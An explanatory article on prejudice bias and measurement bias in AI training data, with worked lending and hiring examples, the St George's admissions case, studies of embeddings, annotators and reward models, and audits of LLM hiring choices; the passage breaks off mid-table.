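# Prejudice bias and measurement bias in AI training data

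## Training data, labels and the two kinds of bias

Prejudice bias and measurement bias are two faults in training data, the examples from which an AI system learns. They matter most where the system makes decisions about people or advises those who do. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare among the fields where institutions use predictions in this way. The software finds patterns in the records of earlier cases, rather than following hand-written rules, and applies them to new people, so a fault in the records can become a fault in the decisions. Lending records carry prejudice bias if a loan officer's low opinion of some group shaped them. They carry measurement bias when they capture what the bank wanted to know inaccurately, with larger errors for some groups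 than for others.

### From features to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses the running example of a bank that wants software to handle loan applications. The bank collects data on past applicants, including their income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards. These are the features, the information the model takes as input. The bank also records a label for each applicant, which is the outcome or judgement the model has to predict. The label might be an outcome, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan, or a judgement, such as whether a loan officer approved the application. In a spreadsheet, either would appear as a column of ones and zeros.

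The model is a mathematical function with numbers that training adjusts until the function's outputs come close to the labels. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the favourable label is. The bank picks a decision threshold, say 0.6, and lends to everyone who scores at least that much.

"Close to the labels" has an exact meaning. In the common version that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write out, training looks for the function *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

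$$L(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for the features of applicant *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* for the label and *f(x<sub>i</sub>)* for the model's output. The formula includes whether applicant *i* would have repaid only if the label records it.

Suppose the label is the officer's past decision, and that among applicants with the same income and credit history, 80% of each group would repay. Officers approved 80% of these applicants from group A and 50% from group B. If some feature lets the model tell the groups apart (a postcode may be enough), the scores that best fit the records are the average labels, 0.8 and 0.5. With the threshold at 0.6, the bank lends to every such applicant from group A and to none from group B.

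Adding more records does not correct biased labels if the new labels are produced in the same way. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses too many cases among women. The model improves after the researcher adds records of more women who had heart attacks. A co-worker is building a model to select lab technicians, using human ratings of past candidates as labels, and it rates women poorly. Adding more women to the data changes nothing, because the new ratings come from the same sort of rater as the old ones.

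Models can also widen a gap in their training data. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on census records in which about 30% of men and 11% of women had a high income, a gap of 19 percentage points. A simple model trained on those records predicted high incomes with a gap of about 34 points, and a version trained without gender data still had a gap of 28. High-earning women were rare in the data, and learning methods tend to discard rare patterns to generalise.

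### Three rates for comparing groups

Debates over whether a model treats groups fairly often involve three rates. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share of the group's qualified people who receive it, and the false positive rate is the share of its unqualified people who do. For lending, with *D* = 1 if a loan is granted and *Y* = 1 if the person would repay, these rates are P(*D* = 1), P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1) and P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0), each calculated within one group.

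Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay. The model approves 48 of them, along with 8 of the 40 who would default. Its selection rate is therefore 56%, its true positive rate is 80% (48/60), and its false positive rate is 20% (8/40). In group B, the bank's file marks only 40 people as good borrowers. The model approves 32 of them and 12 of the other 60, so the selection rate is 44%, while the true and false positive rates are again 80% and 20%. An auditor with only the file will find equal error rates and may well attribute group B's lower selection rate to a real difference in repayment.

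Now suppose the file wrongly gives a bad mark to 20 people in group B who would repay. An officer may have distrusted them, or they may have repaid earlier loans outside the banks, which Mitchell and colleagues give as a reason why credit records may understate the reliability of immigrant borrowers. The model approves 4 of these 20, the same rate as for everyone else with a bad mark. Group B then has 60 good borrowers, and only 36 of them get a loan.

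| | Good borrowers | Approved among them | Approved among the rest | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, by the bank's file | 40 | 32 | 12 of 60 | 44% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, in truth | 60 | 36 | 8 of 40 | 44% | 60% | 20% |

The bank never sees the bottom row. More generally, Hellström and colleagues point out that nearly all statistical tests of a model's fairness rely on the recorded labels being correct, so a model that passes may be just as biased as its records.

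The selection rate avoids this problem because it can be calculated without labels. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes US federal hiring guidelines under which a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 79% of group A's, which would be just below that threshold in a hiring case. But the percentage would be the same if the bank's file were right about everybody, so the selection rate alone cannot show whether the file contains errors.

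### Where the two terms come from

The term "prejudice bias" appears more in trade journalism and on company websites than in research. *Explore How to Detect and Address Machine Learning, AI Bias* (insideBIGDATA, August 2018) covered a white paper by Alegion, a data-labelling company, on four sources of machine-learning bias. *Alegion Outlines the 4 Most Prevalent Types of AI Bias* (insideHPC, 2019) lists them as algorithm bias, sample bias, "prejudicial bias" and measurement bias. *4 human-caused biases we need to fix for machine learning* (The Next Web, October 2018) gave a nearly identical list but used the name "prejudice bias". Alegion is therefore the likely source of the pairing of prejudice bias with measurement bias, though someone may have used it earlier.

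Practitioners' lists show that they broadly agree on what prejudice bias is: stereotypes get into the training examples. The Next Web describes a vision system that learns from thousands of pictures of men writing code and women in kitchens, and infers that coders are men. TechTarget's *What is machine learning bias (AI bias)?* uses the example of medical data in which every nurse is a woman and every doctor a man, and Holdsworth (2023), writing for IBM, gives almost the same one.

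The lists explain measurement bias differently. The Next Web attributes it to a faulty instrument, such as a camera with a colour filter that tints every training picture identically. Taking more pictures with that camera does not correct the bias. TechTarget's examples are weights that someone always rounded up or down and photographs of happy workers who knew that someone was measuring their happiness. Holdsworth attributes measurement bias to incomplete data, as when a college that wants to know what leads to graduation studies only its graduates and so learns nothing about why others drop out.

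That last definition looks like a copying error. Chapman University's *Bias in AI*, one of the sources Holdsworth credits, currently defines measurement bias as data that differ systematically from the true variables of interest. Its example is a model of student success that uses data only from people who finished an online course. The definition is close to the researchers' own, but the example is about people missing from the data, which most researchers would call sampling bias. IBM's version seems to have kept the example and changed the definition to fit it.

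Measurement bias is an older term from epidemiology, where, according to Hellström and colleagues, it means error in observation, whether from a badly calibrated instrument or from the observer. They add that a standard dictionary of epidemiology lists 37 kinds of bias that can affect data. They rarely found measurement bias mentioned in the machine-learning work they surveyed in 2020. Suresh and Guttag's definition has since spread. In their account, a feature or label usually stands in for something that can't be observed directly, as a credit score does for creditworthiness, and measurement bias arises when the stand-in is poor or works differently for different groups. The glossary by Schwartz and colleagues uses nearly the same wording but has no entry for prejudice bias.

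Examples from bank lending show how these meanings of measurement bias differ. The Next Web's covers a scanner that misreads every income by the same amount. IBM's covers a dataset that includes only people who got loans, and the researchers' covers a credit score that understates the reliability of some communities.

### What researchers say instead

Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm from machine-learning systems into seven types, according to the stage at which each arises.

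| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | An accurate picture of the world still produces a harmful model | Numerical representations of words that tie "nurse" to women |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little of some part of the population | ImageNet, an image collection with about 45% of its pictures from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor or uneven stand-in | Arrests in place of crimes, where police watch minority communities more closely |
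| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General language tools that misread emojis and local rap lyrics in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens differences in accuracy | Compact models that keep mainly the most frequent features |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet | Two face benchmarks with 7.4% and 4.4% dark-skinned women |
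| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Scores for the risk of future crime that help to set the length of a sentence |

Prejudice bias has no row of its own. This scheme puts the prejudices of people who label data under measurement bias, and stereotypes from the wider society under historical bias. Other researchers classify such cases differently. For example, a bank officer may have refused a good applicant out of dislike for the applicant's group, and that refusal may now serve as a label. Suresh and Guttag treat such human decisions as proxies for something unobservable, so the error would be measurement bias. Hellström and colleagues reserve "annotator bias" for people who label training examples by hand, and count real past loan decisions as historical bias. Kamishima and colleagues called the error "negative legacy" and used "prejudice" for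 any statistical dependence between a sensitive feature, such as gender, and the other variables. By their definition, the census income gap is prejudice even if every figure is correct and nobody who compiled the data held a stereotype.

Mitchell and colleagues use only two categories. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or measurement errors. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) applies this distinction to redlining, the discriminatory practice of marking off minority neighbourhoods on a map. Discriminatory housing policy has changed where people live, so even a perfectly accurate list of addresses reflects societal bias. A list that is wrong about some people's housing more often than about others' has statistical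 bias. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment about crime. If someone could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect an unjust society, including in which acts the law treats as crimes.

The two categories require different responses, which is the best argument for keeping them apart. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which measurement bias and historical bias left very similar patterns in the observable data, even though the suitable correction depends heavily on which of them is present. The bank's auditor faced this problem with group B.

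### Working definitions

From here on, *prejudice bias* means distortion that enters data because a stereotype about a group, or hostility to it, shaped a label, a description or the choice of examples. *Measurement bias* means a systematic gap between what is recorded and the quantity it is meant to measure, where the gap differs between groups. This includes gaps left by incomplete records. A single label can show both biases, because prejudice bias is defined by its cause and measurement bias by the kind of error. Neither term covers *recorded inequality*, a real difference between groups that past or present injustice caused and that the data report accurately. Researchers use the term *historical bias* for recorded inequality and much of prejudice bias. *Label bias* means that labels are systematically less favourable to a group than the truth warrants, whatever the reason. The 20 bad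 marks in group B are an example.

These definitions exclude some of the practitioners' examples. The Next Web's colour filter is measurement bias only if the tint makes some groups harder to recognise than others. IBM's college example shows *under-representation* instead, meaning the data has too few examples of a group compared with its share of the people the system will judge. Loan repayments missing from the files of people in the data do count as measurement bias if they are missing more often for one group.

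Statisticians use "bias" in another sense. Mitchell and colleagues point out that in statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a procedure for calculating an unknown quantity from data, and not of the data itself. An estimator's bias is the difference between the average of its estimates over all possible samples and the quantity it estimates. Its variance is how much the estimates scatter from sample to sample. A straight line fitted to a curved relation between income and repayment has high bias and low variance, because its errors are much the same whichever applicants the bank samples. A very flexible curve has low bias but high variance, because it changes with the accidents of each sample. The Next Web lists this statistical bias as "algorithm bias", and it need not involve social groups.

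Enough variety in the data can cancel out random errors, which balance out on average, as Schwartz and colleagues put it, but it can't cancel out systematic ones. TechTarget conflates the two meanings of bias when it suggests that variety should cancel out biases in general. In group B, the file marks 40 people in 100 as good borrowers when the true number is 60. An estimator with no statistical bias and almost no variance will put the share at 40% if it uses that file, and a million more files with the same fault would give the same result.

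## Prejudice bias: how stereotypes enter training data

An officer's distrust was one possible explanation for the 20 wrong marks in group B. Such attitudes can reach a model by four routes: past decisions used as labels, text and pictures that stereotype groups, the judgements of people hired to rate examples, and the choice of which examples to collect. Researchers have documented all four, but the evidence that a stereotype was the cause is much stronger in some cases than in others.

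### Decisions that become labels

The clearest case of prejudice bias predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. The school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Franglen, himself an assessor, hoped the program would save time and treat applicants more consistently, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

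Franglen studied how the assessors chose applicants, then wrote rules to imitate their choices. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen fitted the rules by hand, whereas a modern system would fit them automatically. But the panel's gradings were in effect labels, because he built the program to reproduce them and judged it by how well it did so.

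The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes coming across an administrator who was running the program in November 1986. Collier, who taught at the school, asked the administrator to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same form was marked female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator explained that the "white male" version would get an interview and the other a rejection.

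IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants lost 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman. Its account differs from Collier's on whether a higher score was better or worse, but the two penalties add up to Collier's gap of 18. On those figures, the same form would have scored about 22 for a white woman and 34 for a man with a non-European name.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. Its inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's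 Medical School*, 1988).

Franglen's test could not have exposed the problem because it measured the program's agreement with the panel. If both rejected someone for having a foreign name, that counted as a success. When an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions. They did, which is why they reproduced the panel's prejudice. Any record of officials' decisions, including arrest records, can carry prejudice in this way.

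The program made the prejudice visible because Collier could run the same application twice with two answers changed, a test nobody can run on a committee. Lowry and Macpherson point out that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which raises the question of what other schools were doing.

### Text and pictures that carry stereotypes

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, which has no column of decisions to inspect, so researchers have looked for stereotypes in word embeddings. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains that an embedding represents each word as a point in a space, typically with 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Software calculates each word's position from the words that appear near it in a large body of text.

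Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to embeddings. The original, the Implicit Association Test, measures how readily people pair one group of words with another. The embedding version needs two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant terms. For each target word *w*, it compares the average closeness to the pleasant set *A* with the average closeness to the unpleasant set *B*:

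$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Closeness here is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.3 with the pleasant words and 0.1 with the unpleasant ones, its score is the difference, 0.2. The test subtracts the average score of the insects from the average score of the flowers, then divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. A result near zero means the embedding associates both sets with pleasantness about equally.

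Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, which is harmless, but European-American first names also came out as more pleasant than African-American ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the finding with larger word lists, but found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names. Gender stereotypes in embeddings seem to involve roles more than sentiment. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites the best-known example, an embedding that completed "man is to computer programmer" with "woman is to homemaker".

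Tests for stereotypes in word embeddings have no outside standard to check their results against. If an embedding places "nurse" near words for women, that may reflect a stereotype, or it may record an actual inequality, since most nurses are women.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age, which can be checked against census records. They collected about 1.4 million online images and videos, including Google image results for 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker". Women looked younger than men in every collection. People estimated the ages in the main Google set, and their own assumptions might have swayed them, so the team also used pictures of celebrities whose real ages were public.

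| Collection | Images | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb, a film database | 451,562 | Public records | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | 149,889 | Public records | 5.4 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | 57,972 | Public records | 3.3 years |
| UTK, a set of faces for training software | 24,106 | Software estimates | 5.1 years |

US census data show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce since 2009, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. In sales, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older. The researchers had to make this comparison across whole industries because the census data do not break down age by both gender and occupation. The comparison is coarse, but a finer breakdown seems unlikely to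 show that pictures with the age gap reversed were accurate.

The celebrity figures are weaker evidence of a stereotype than they look. Guilbeault and colleagues think hiring in entertainment probably explains part of them. If film studios prefer younger women, a database of actors that shows this is accurate about actors, and it misleads only when a model generalizes from actors to all women.

The same association appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 3,495 categories. Eight other models showed similar patterns. The team also had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, with 0.9 years less experience, and gave its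 highest ratings to older men.

In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues found that the pictures also affect what people believe. Participants searched Google for an image of an occupation and then guessed the average age of people who do that job. Those who picked a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who picked a picture of a man. So the pictures can strengthen the stereotype they reflect, and people who hold it will produce some of the next generation of training data. Guilbeault and colleagues did not establish how the distortion got into online media and left that question to future research.

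### Annotators and the ratings behind chatbots

Developers often pay people to label examples by hand. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic content. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

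They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller set marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that crowdworkers had not labeled offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for those users. If the crowdworkers' labels were already too harsh on the dialect, the true rate of false alarms was even higher.

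Human ratings now shape chatbots too. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *S*. For a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(S(c)-S(r)\right)$$

The function *σ* converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to mark down a dialect, the reward model can learn the same bias, and the chatbot can then learn it from the reward model.

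In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the texts into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. Every model was worse at picking the better answer in the converted texts. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model scored a refusal highest in mainstream English, but in the dialect version it gave the highest score to an answer that gave away the PIN.

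All 17 models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, but this result is less secure because the conversion may have produced awkward sentences. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, only six models favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American English. The drop in accuracy may not come from prejudiced raters. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data and suggest that this explains part of the drop, which would make that part a result of under-representation rather than prejudice.

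A preference for standard English in a chatbot's replies is not always a sign of prejudice either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. But when *DialectLLM* (2026) asked native speakers of several other varieties of English to compare replies, they often found strong dialect features natural in a user's message but inappropriate in an assistant's.

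Other tests vary the group and keep everything else the same. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on votes from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, then gave it two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". The model scored the woman's copy higher about 90% of the time. It scored a copy beginning "I am black" higher than one beginning "I am white" about 79% of the time. When the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 9 points. Seven underlying models showed such shifts, which led Kumar and colleagues to suspect that the bias came from the data.

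These shifts favour the groups that usually suffer from prejudice. They may have little to do with anyone's view of those groups, since an answer with either gendered opening nearly always beat the same answer without one. Perhaps forum users just liked answers with a personal touch.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models for stereotypes by giving them a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the opposite. Another test, which swapped only the pronouns in a sentence, gave mixed results. Six models leaned towards the male versions, four towards the female ones, and six neither way.

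The evidence for blaming the raters for all this is thin. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that the models they studied most closely had partly overlapping preference data and still leaned in different directions on the pronoun test. How well a model avoided stereotypes depended more on the family of language model it was built on than on its rank on a standard benchmark. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces such biases to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Some of what looks like annotators' prejudice may therefore come from web text.

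### Who gets into the picture

Stereotypes can skew a collection of photographs even if every photograph is genuine and correctly labeled. For example, a developer who wants pictures of programmers might download the top search results. Those results depend on choices made by the people who took the pictures, the editors who published them and the engineers who built the search engine. A stereotype that influences any of these choices can change who appears in the collection.

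The UTK faces in the table above are an example. Developers use such sets to train vision software, and the women in the UTK set are about five years younger than the men. Software estimated those ages, so its errors could account for some of the gap. But Guilbeault and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in two other training sets, from Flickr and Google News. The effect of choosing examples may also be stronger for pictures than for text. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes earlier work by Guilbeault and others that found consistently stronger gender biases in online images than in text.

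Most research on who appears in which job has looked at what models produce. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found gender bias in common sets of training images and more bias in the models trained on them. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), researchers had image generators draw each occupation 100 times. Depending on the model, 97 to 100 of the programmers and 82 to 99 of the scientists looked male. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that most occupations yielded only male images, a far greater imbalance than in real employment.

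These results don't show the make-up of the training pictures, because models can widen a gap in their data, as the census test by Kamishima and colleagues showed. A generator that draws only male programmers may have learned from a set with a fair number of women. The real-world benchmark can also be unclear, because it depends on which job a word like "cleaner" refers to. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares pictures of cleaners with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure combines janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% women.

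### Does anyone have to mean harm?

Prejudice bias, as defined here, does not require deliberate prejudice. Franglen wanted consistency, and by Collier's account a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Collier also says that many of the staff were racist and sexist. The assessors' motives matter a great deal for blame, but the program would have copied the same gradings whether they felt contempt for foreign applicants or had never examined their habits.

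Prejudice bias requires a stereotype or hostility behind the distortion, so ignorance alone is not enough. An annotator may mark a tweet as offensive because the dialect sounds aggressive, which is a stereotype. Another may not know that a word is friendly in that dialect. In a related experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them the likely dialect or the author's likely race. Without that information, workers answered "yes" for 42.5% of the African American English tweets. The figure was 33.1% for workers who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those who had to consider the author's race.

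So a good part of the harshness was open to revision. Perhaps the information corrected a misreading or reminded the workers to check a stereotype. Sap and colleagues also suggest that workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the original labelling was prejudice bias.

### Dislike, false beliefs and true generalisations

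Economists distinguish several reasons why someone might treat two groups differently. In the 1950s Gary Becker studied discrimination that comes from dislike, in which an employer or lender would rather avoid a group, even at some cost. In the 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow studied *statistical discrimination*, in which a decision-maker who dislikes no one uses a group's average to fill in what they don't know about a person. Later economists added the case in which the decision-maker is wrong about the average.

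A loan officer can refuse the same applicant for any of these reasons. Suppose the officer rates applicants' reliability out of 100 and lends to those who reach 65. In a standard model of statistical discrimination, the officer's estimate is

$$\hat{q}=\lambda s+(1-\lambda)\mu_g$$

where *s* is the rating that the applicant's own file suggests, *μ<sub>g</sub>* is the average for the applicant's group, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the file can be trusted. Take two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, whose files both suggest 70, and let *λ* be 0.6. Group A's average is 60, so its applicant gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, and a loan.

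| Reason | Group B's true average | What the officer does | Result for B's applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 60 | Estimates 66 but demands 70 from group B | Refusal |
| False belief | 60 | Thinks the average is 50 and estimates 62 | Refusal |
| True generalisation | 50 | Knows the average is 50 and estimates 62 | Refusal |

The bank's records show the same refusal each time. Dislike and false belief clearly produce prejudice bias. The age stereotype that Guilbeault and colleagues studied is a false belief, at least about the workforce, and people can hold it without disliking women. The embedding tests with African-American names come closer to capturing dislike, because they measure pleasantness.

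A true generalisation is harder to classify, but it can still cause prejudice bias under the definition used here. In this model, the officer makes the best estimates available by using the group average, and those estimates are correct on average for each group. But if two applicants are equally reliable, their files will look the same on average, and the officer will still rate the one from group B an average of 4 points lower, because 0.4 × (60 − 50) = 4. If the label is meant to describe the person, it is systematically too low for good applicants from group B because of a belief about their group. A table that correctly reported the two averages would instead be recorded inequality.

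Labels based on accurate stereotypes are included here because a model trained on them treats the officer's guess as a fact about the applicant. If the model is given only part of the file, it can also use the group average a second time. Some readers will find it a stretch to call a true belief "prejudice". Guilbeault and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether common stereotypes are accurate, and the definition does not settle it.

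The formula also implies a remedy, which is to find out more about the individual, because the group average drops out as *λ* approaches 1. Lowry and Macpherson made much the same argument about medicine in 1988. They wrote that some overseas doctors did lack the English they needed, but that rejecting everyone with a foreign name was an inefficient way to deal with that, and better language tests would do more good. The generalisation didn't even apply at St George's, where the program screened only people who had used the standard British university application form. According to Lowry and Macpherson, all of them would have had a good command of English.

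## Decisions made by models trained on prejudiced data

The St George's program used surnames and birthplaces in place of race. These were proxy features, inputs that reveal group membership indirectly. A modern model can learn to use such features without anyone choosing them, because training gives weight to any input that helps predict the label. If prejudice has shaped the labels, clues to a person's group help predict those labels.

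### How a word comes to carry a penalty

Suppose an employer has old CVs from 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified. Its recruiters invited 50% of the men and 30% of the women to interviews. The employer deletes the names and the gender field, then trains a model to predict the invitations. The word "women's", as in "women's football team", appears on 100 of the women's CVs and on none of the men's.

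| CVs | Who sent them | Invited | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 100 women | 30 | 0.30 |
| Without it | 500 men and 400 women | 250 + 120 = 370 | 0.41 |

If the word is the model's only clue, the function that best fits these records is

$$f(w)=0.41-0.11w$$

where *w* is 1 if the CV contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The recruiters may never have noticed the word. They invited women who used it at the same rate as other women, and it lowers the score only because it marks the applicant as a woman. With a threshold of 0.35, the employer rejects all 100 of these women, although its recruiters had invited 30 of them. The other 400 women do better than before, because the model can't tell them from the men.

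Suppose the developers then make the model ignore "women's", but three other phrases each appear twice as often on women's CVs as on men's, independently of one another. A CV with all three is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to be a woman's as a man's. Its best-fitting score is 8/9 × 0.30 + 1/9 × 0.50 = 0.32, again below the threshold. None of the phrases would look suspicious alone. The model also rejects the men whose CVs contain all three, who make up one in nine of this group.

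Deleting the group field works only if nothing else in the record is related to the group. It can also hide the problem, because an employer that has deleted the field can no longer compare the selection rates of men and women.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon ran into this problem with a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Five people familiar with the work told Reuters that a team had been building the tool since 2014 (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, 2018). Its models learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). In 2015 it emerged that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

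Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had identified, but Reuters's sources said there was no guarantee that the programs would not find other ways to discriminate. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives the lack of a guarantee as the reason Amazon dropped the tool by early 2017. The Arab News reprint of the Reuters story suggests that Amazon dropped it because the results were almost random.

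Amazon's hiring tool may have learned its bias from prejudiced hiring, and people often cite it as proof that this happens, but the public record doesn't establish the cause. Amazon has not released the data, and it remains unclear which label the models learned to predict. If they looked for CVs that resembled those of earlier applicants, a shortage of women among those applicants would have been enough for the models to count the word "women's" against a CV. The fault would then be under-representation, perhaps along with real inequality in who becomes an engineer, even if no recruiter had rejected a woman unfairly.

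### Audits with matched CVs

Amazon's team could trace the penalty to particular terms. That is much harder with a large language model, so researchers compare the model's answers to matched CVs, which are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or gender. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from the name. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and the CVs with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

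A name can also suggest class or education, and a single name may have unusual associations, so auditors use many names for each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several early results on CV screening, which conflicted. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which can rank CVs by their similarity to a job advert, and found that they favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

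Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 through the same test. They took 6,006 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs with one "yes" and one "no" affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

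$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}\approx 2.12\%$$

In the table, which shows six of the models, a positive number means that the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | no clear gap |
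| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

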